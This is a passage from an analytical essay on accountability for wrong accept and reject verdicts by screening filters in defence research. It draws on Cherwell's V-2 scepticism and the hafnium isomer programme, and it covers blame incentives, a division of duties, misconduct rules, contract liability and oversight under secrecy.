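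Phillips (2024), in *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government*, writes that Cherwell called the rocket a scientific impossibility, and that the argument centred on the weight of the warhead. The inflated estimate of the rocket's size made his case look stronger. He may have been right that Germany could not build the giant solid-fuel rocket others described to him, but he was wrong to reject every long-range rocket because one design would not work. A filter makes the same mistake if it fills in a detail that the claim left open and then rejects the claim because of it.

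Cherwell's doubts did not become policy, so the case offers limited evidence of the harm a false reject can do. Duncan Sandys, the minister who led the inquiry, kept the question open. In *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (1943), he judged a range of 200 miles "by no means impossible" if the Germans had a powerful new fuel. British bombers attacked Peenemünde that August. By the autumn, according to Air Chief Marshal Hill's despatch in The Gazette, the evidence of new weapons was beginning to convince even the most sceptical.

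The first V-2 to hit London killed three people in Chiswick in September 1944. Cherwell's error is well known because Germany finished the rocket and British archives kept the dated reports. If the Germans had given up after a few failed launches, his argument would probably have been seen as good judgement.

### How the asymmetry affects officials

An official who wants to avoid blame has a reason to prefer false rejects, which usually stay hidden unless someone else succeeds, to false accepts, which leave a failed experiment and a bill. Let *a* be the blame for a false accept multiplied by the chance that it comes to light, and *b* the same product for a false reject. If *p* is the probability that the hypothesis is right, the official risks less blame by approving a test only when

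*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose that 90% of false accepts come to light but only 5% of false rejects, and that both bring equal blame when they do. To minimise blame, the official will refuse any hypothesis with less than about a 95% chance of being right. The laboratory in the coating example should test any hypothesis with more than a 5% chance. Nearly all the hypotheses worth testing would fall between those two figures, so the official would refuse them, and few of those mistakes would come to light.

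Officials face the opposite pressure when missing a weapon would be a disaster. If a false reject would bring 1,000 times as much blame, the official's threshold falls to about 2%, and money goes to hypotheses that are not worth a test. Zimmerman describes this fear and how it can be used to justify research. He recalls Hooper, whom physicists remember only for dismissing Enrico Fermi's 1939 request that the US Navy fund work on uranium explosives. Zimmerman did not want to oppose hafnium on instinct alone, so he went to JASON. Meanwhile, an intelligence official told him that a large, mysterious site in Russia might be working on isomers. Zimmerman compares this to a British intelligence paper written after the Second World War, which warned that other powers would experiment with carrier pigeons if Britain did not.

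Commissioning an independent analysis was a good response to that fear, because it replaced a guess about blame with an estimate of *p*. A programme can also change the incentives. Testing a random sample of rejects reveals some false rejects without waiting for a rival to find them. The programme should also judge managers on the quality of their decisions over many hypotheses, so that a well-chosen test that fails does not count against them. Executive Order 14303 of May 2025 gives managers some support by calling on federal agencies to accept negative results as positive outcomes.

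### Dividing the duties

The table proposes a division of duties for a defence pipeline. No current rule requires it.

| Role | Answers for | Record to keep | Repair | Grounds for sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the filter works as described | Model versions, instructions, changes, known faults | Correct the fault and list the verdicts it affected | Hiding a fault; changing the model without notice |
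| Testing body | The reported error rates and their limits | Sealed test claims, all results, conditions the test did not cover | Test again after each change | Altering results; leaking test claims |
| Programme manager | The choice of filter, threshold, review hours and spending | Expected losses, reasons for the threshold, dissenting advice and the replies to it | Stop the filter, reopen decisions, pay for new tests | Ignoring a known fault; suppressing dissent |
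| Reviewer | Judgements on the items he or she read | First and final scores, reasons, sources opened, time available | Reassess the affected items | Signing for unread work as if it had been read |
| Investigator | A fair account of the causes | Evidence, findings on every role, disagreements | Recommend changes and check that they happen | Concealing findings or a conflict of interest |

An investigator should be appointed and funded before anything goes wrong, and neither the appointment nor the budget should depend on the programme manager. The investigator can trace a hypothesis through the pipeline using its provenance record, and use the reviewer's locked first score to determine whether the human or the machine made the error.

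The programme manager bears the most responsibility because the manager controls the conditions under which everyone else works. However, this could shift blame from reviewers to a manager who also lacked control over the cause of the error. If a manager asks for 231 hours of review and the agency pays for 30, the manager should record the request and the refusal. The official who refused must then explain the result.

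In the hafnium case, this division would have required Stickley to answer the August 2003 letter with reasons, and an investigator could have heard the Argonne team even if Khan found it disruptive. Cherwell would have had to record "solid fuel" as an assumption and state what evidence would change his mind, so anyone who knew Goddard's work could have challenged the assumption. Neither record would have guaranteed a better decision, since DARPA carried on despite having two critical reviews.

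### Misconduct rules and honest error

The White House science office's December 2000 federal policy on research misconduct defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and explicitly excludes honest error and differences of opinion. A finding of misconduct requires a preponderance of evidence that someone departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The Department of Defense adopted this approach in Instruction 3210.7 of May 2004. The department has been rewriting many of its rules, so a programme should confirm which edition applies.

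On the known facts, these rules would not cover either historical error. Cherwell was wrong in good faith. Physics Today describes reviews that found serious flaws in Collins's 1999 experiment, but flawed work is not misconduct, and the article reports no finding of misconduct.

The policy covers reviewing research as well as performing it. A reviewer who invents a first score after seeing the filter's answer has made up data, so the policy could apply. It could also apply to a scientist who submits a citation that a machine invented while recklessly ignoring signs that it is false. The machine cannot commit misconduct, because the rules depend on a person's state of mind.

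If Ben, who signed the list without reading it, was merely negligent, the rules do not cover his case. He committed no misconduct, but he also made no honest error of judgement, because he made no judgement. The laboratory has to deal with him through ordinary management, for example by retraining him or removing his authority to approve tests. It should do so only after checking that he had enough time to read the list.

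### What a contract can recover

Research contracts rarely let the government recover money because a hypothesis was wrong. Under a typical cost-reimbursement contract, the contractor promises its best efforts and the government pays the allowable costs. If a careful team makes compound X and the coating fails, it has still done what it promised. The government can end the contract for its own convenience, as it could have ended the isomer work in 2002, but it still pays for work already done.

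The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its damages, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. A supplier could therefore be liable if it reported 90% accuracy after its own tests had shown 70%, but a wrong verdict alone would not make it liable if it had reported its accuracy honestly.

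If the laboratory buys the filter as a commercial product, the government's standard terms have long excluded the supplier's liability for consequential damages unless the supplier gives an express warranty. A lost discovery would probably count as such damage. Elish recalls that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed software ownership without liability among the barriers to accountability in 1996, and the problem remains. Negotiating different terms would be hard. Filter B costs $76 to run on 1,000 claims and loses about 18 good coatings, worth $7.2 million at $400,000 each. No supplier would insure such losses for anything near the price of running the filter.

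A contract can more realistically cover what the supplier controls. It can require the filter to pass the laboratory's acceptance test. It can require the supplier to announce every model change, keep old versions available for an inquiry, and refund the fee or correct the fault if accuracy falls below an agreed level. DARPA also uses agreements called other transactions, which fall outside most purchasing rules, so the parties have to negotiate these terms themselves.

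Aircrew have the most to lose from a wrong verdict, but they may have the least legal recourse. Under a Supreme Court doctrine from 1950, members of the armed forces generally cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) often protects the manufacturer too, if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about. A crew injured by a failed coating may therefore depend on military compensation. Because that money will not come from whoever made the error, there is a strong reason to put the most careful human check before the first crewed flight.

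### Inquiry under secrecy

Secrecy shuts out the kind of critics who exposed the hafnium programme. Physicists outside the government could criticise it because Collins had published his work, and Zimmerman could talk to Weinberger because nothing he told her was classified. Even so, Khan later warned former panel members not to speak to Weinberger.

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment, but this helps only if someone with access notices and objects. A cleared scientist can challenge a classification through official channels, and federal law protects contractors' employees who report gross mismanagement to an inspector general or to Congress. These channels work best for a visible false accept. A false reject inside a classified pipeline may be known only to the filter's developer and a reviewer who saw it in a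 random sample, and neither has much reason to report it.

In a classified programme, the investigator therefore needs the right clearances and access to both the rejected and the funded hypotheses from the start. The investigator should come from another organisation and report to someone above the programme manager. Where few specialists have clearance, the investigator can remove the sensitive details and ask outsiders a narrower question. For example, a physicist can check whether a process that uses 16 units of energy to release 2.45 makes sense without knowing what the weapon is for.

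The programme can also publish its number of verdicts, tests and known errors without describing any hypothesis, unless the totals themselves reveal something sensitive. Congress or an auditor could then notice a filter that has supposedly never discarded a good idea, and ask how many of its rejects anyone has tested. Outsiders could not judge from the totals whether a particular decision was careless.
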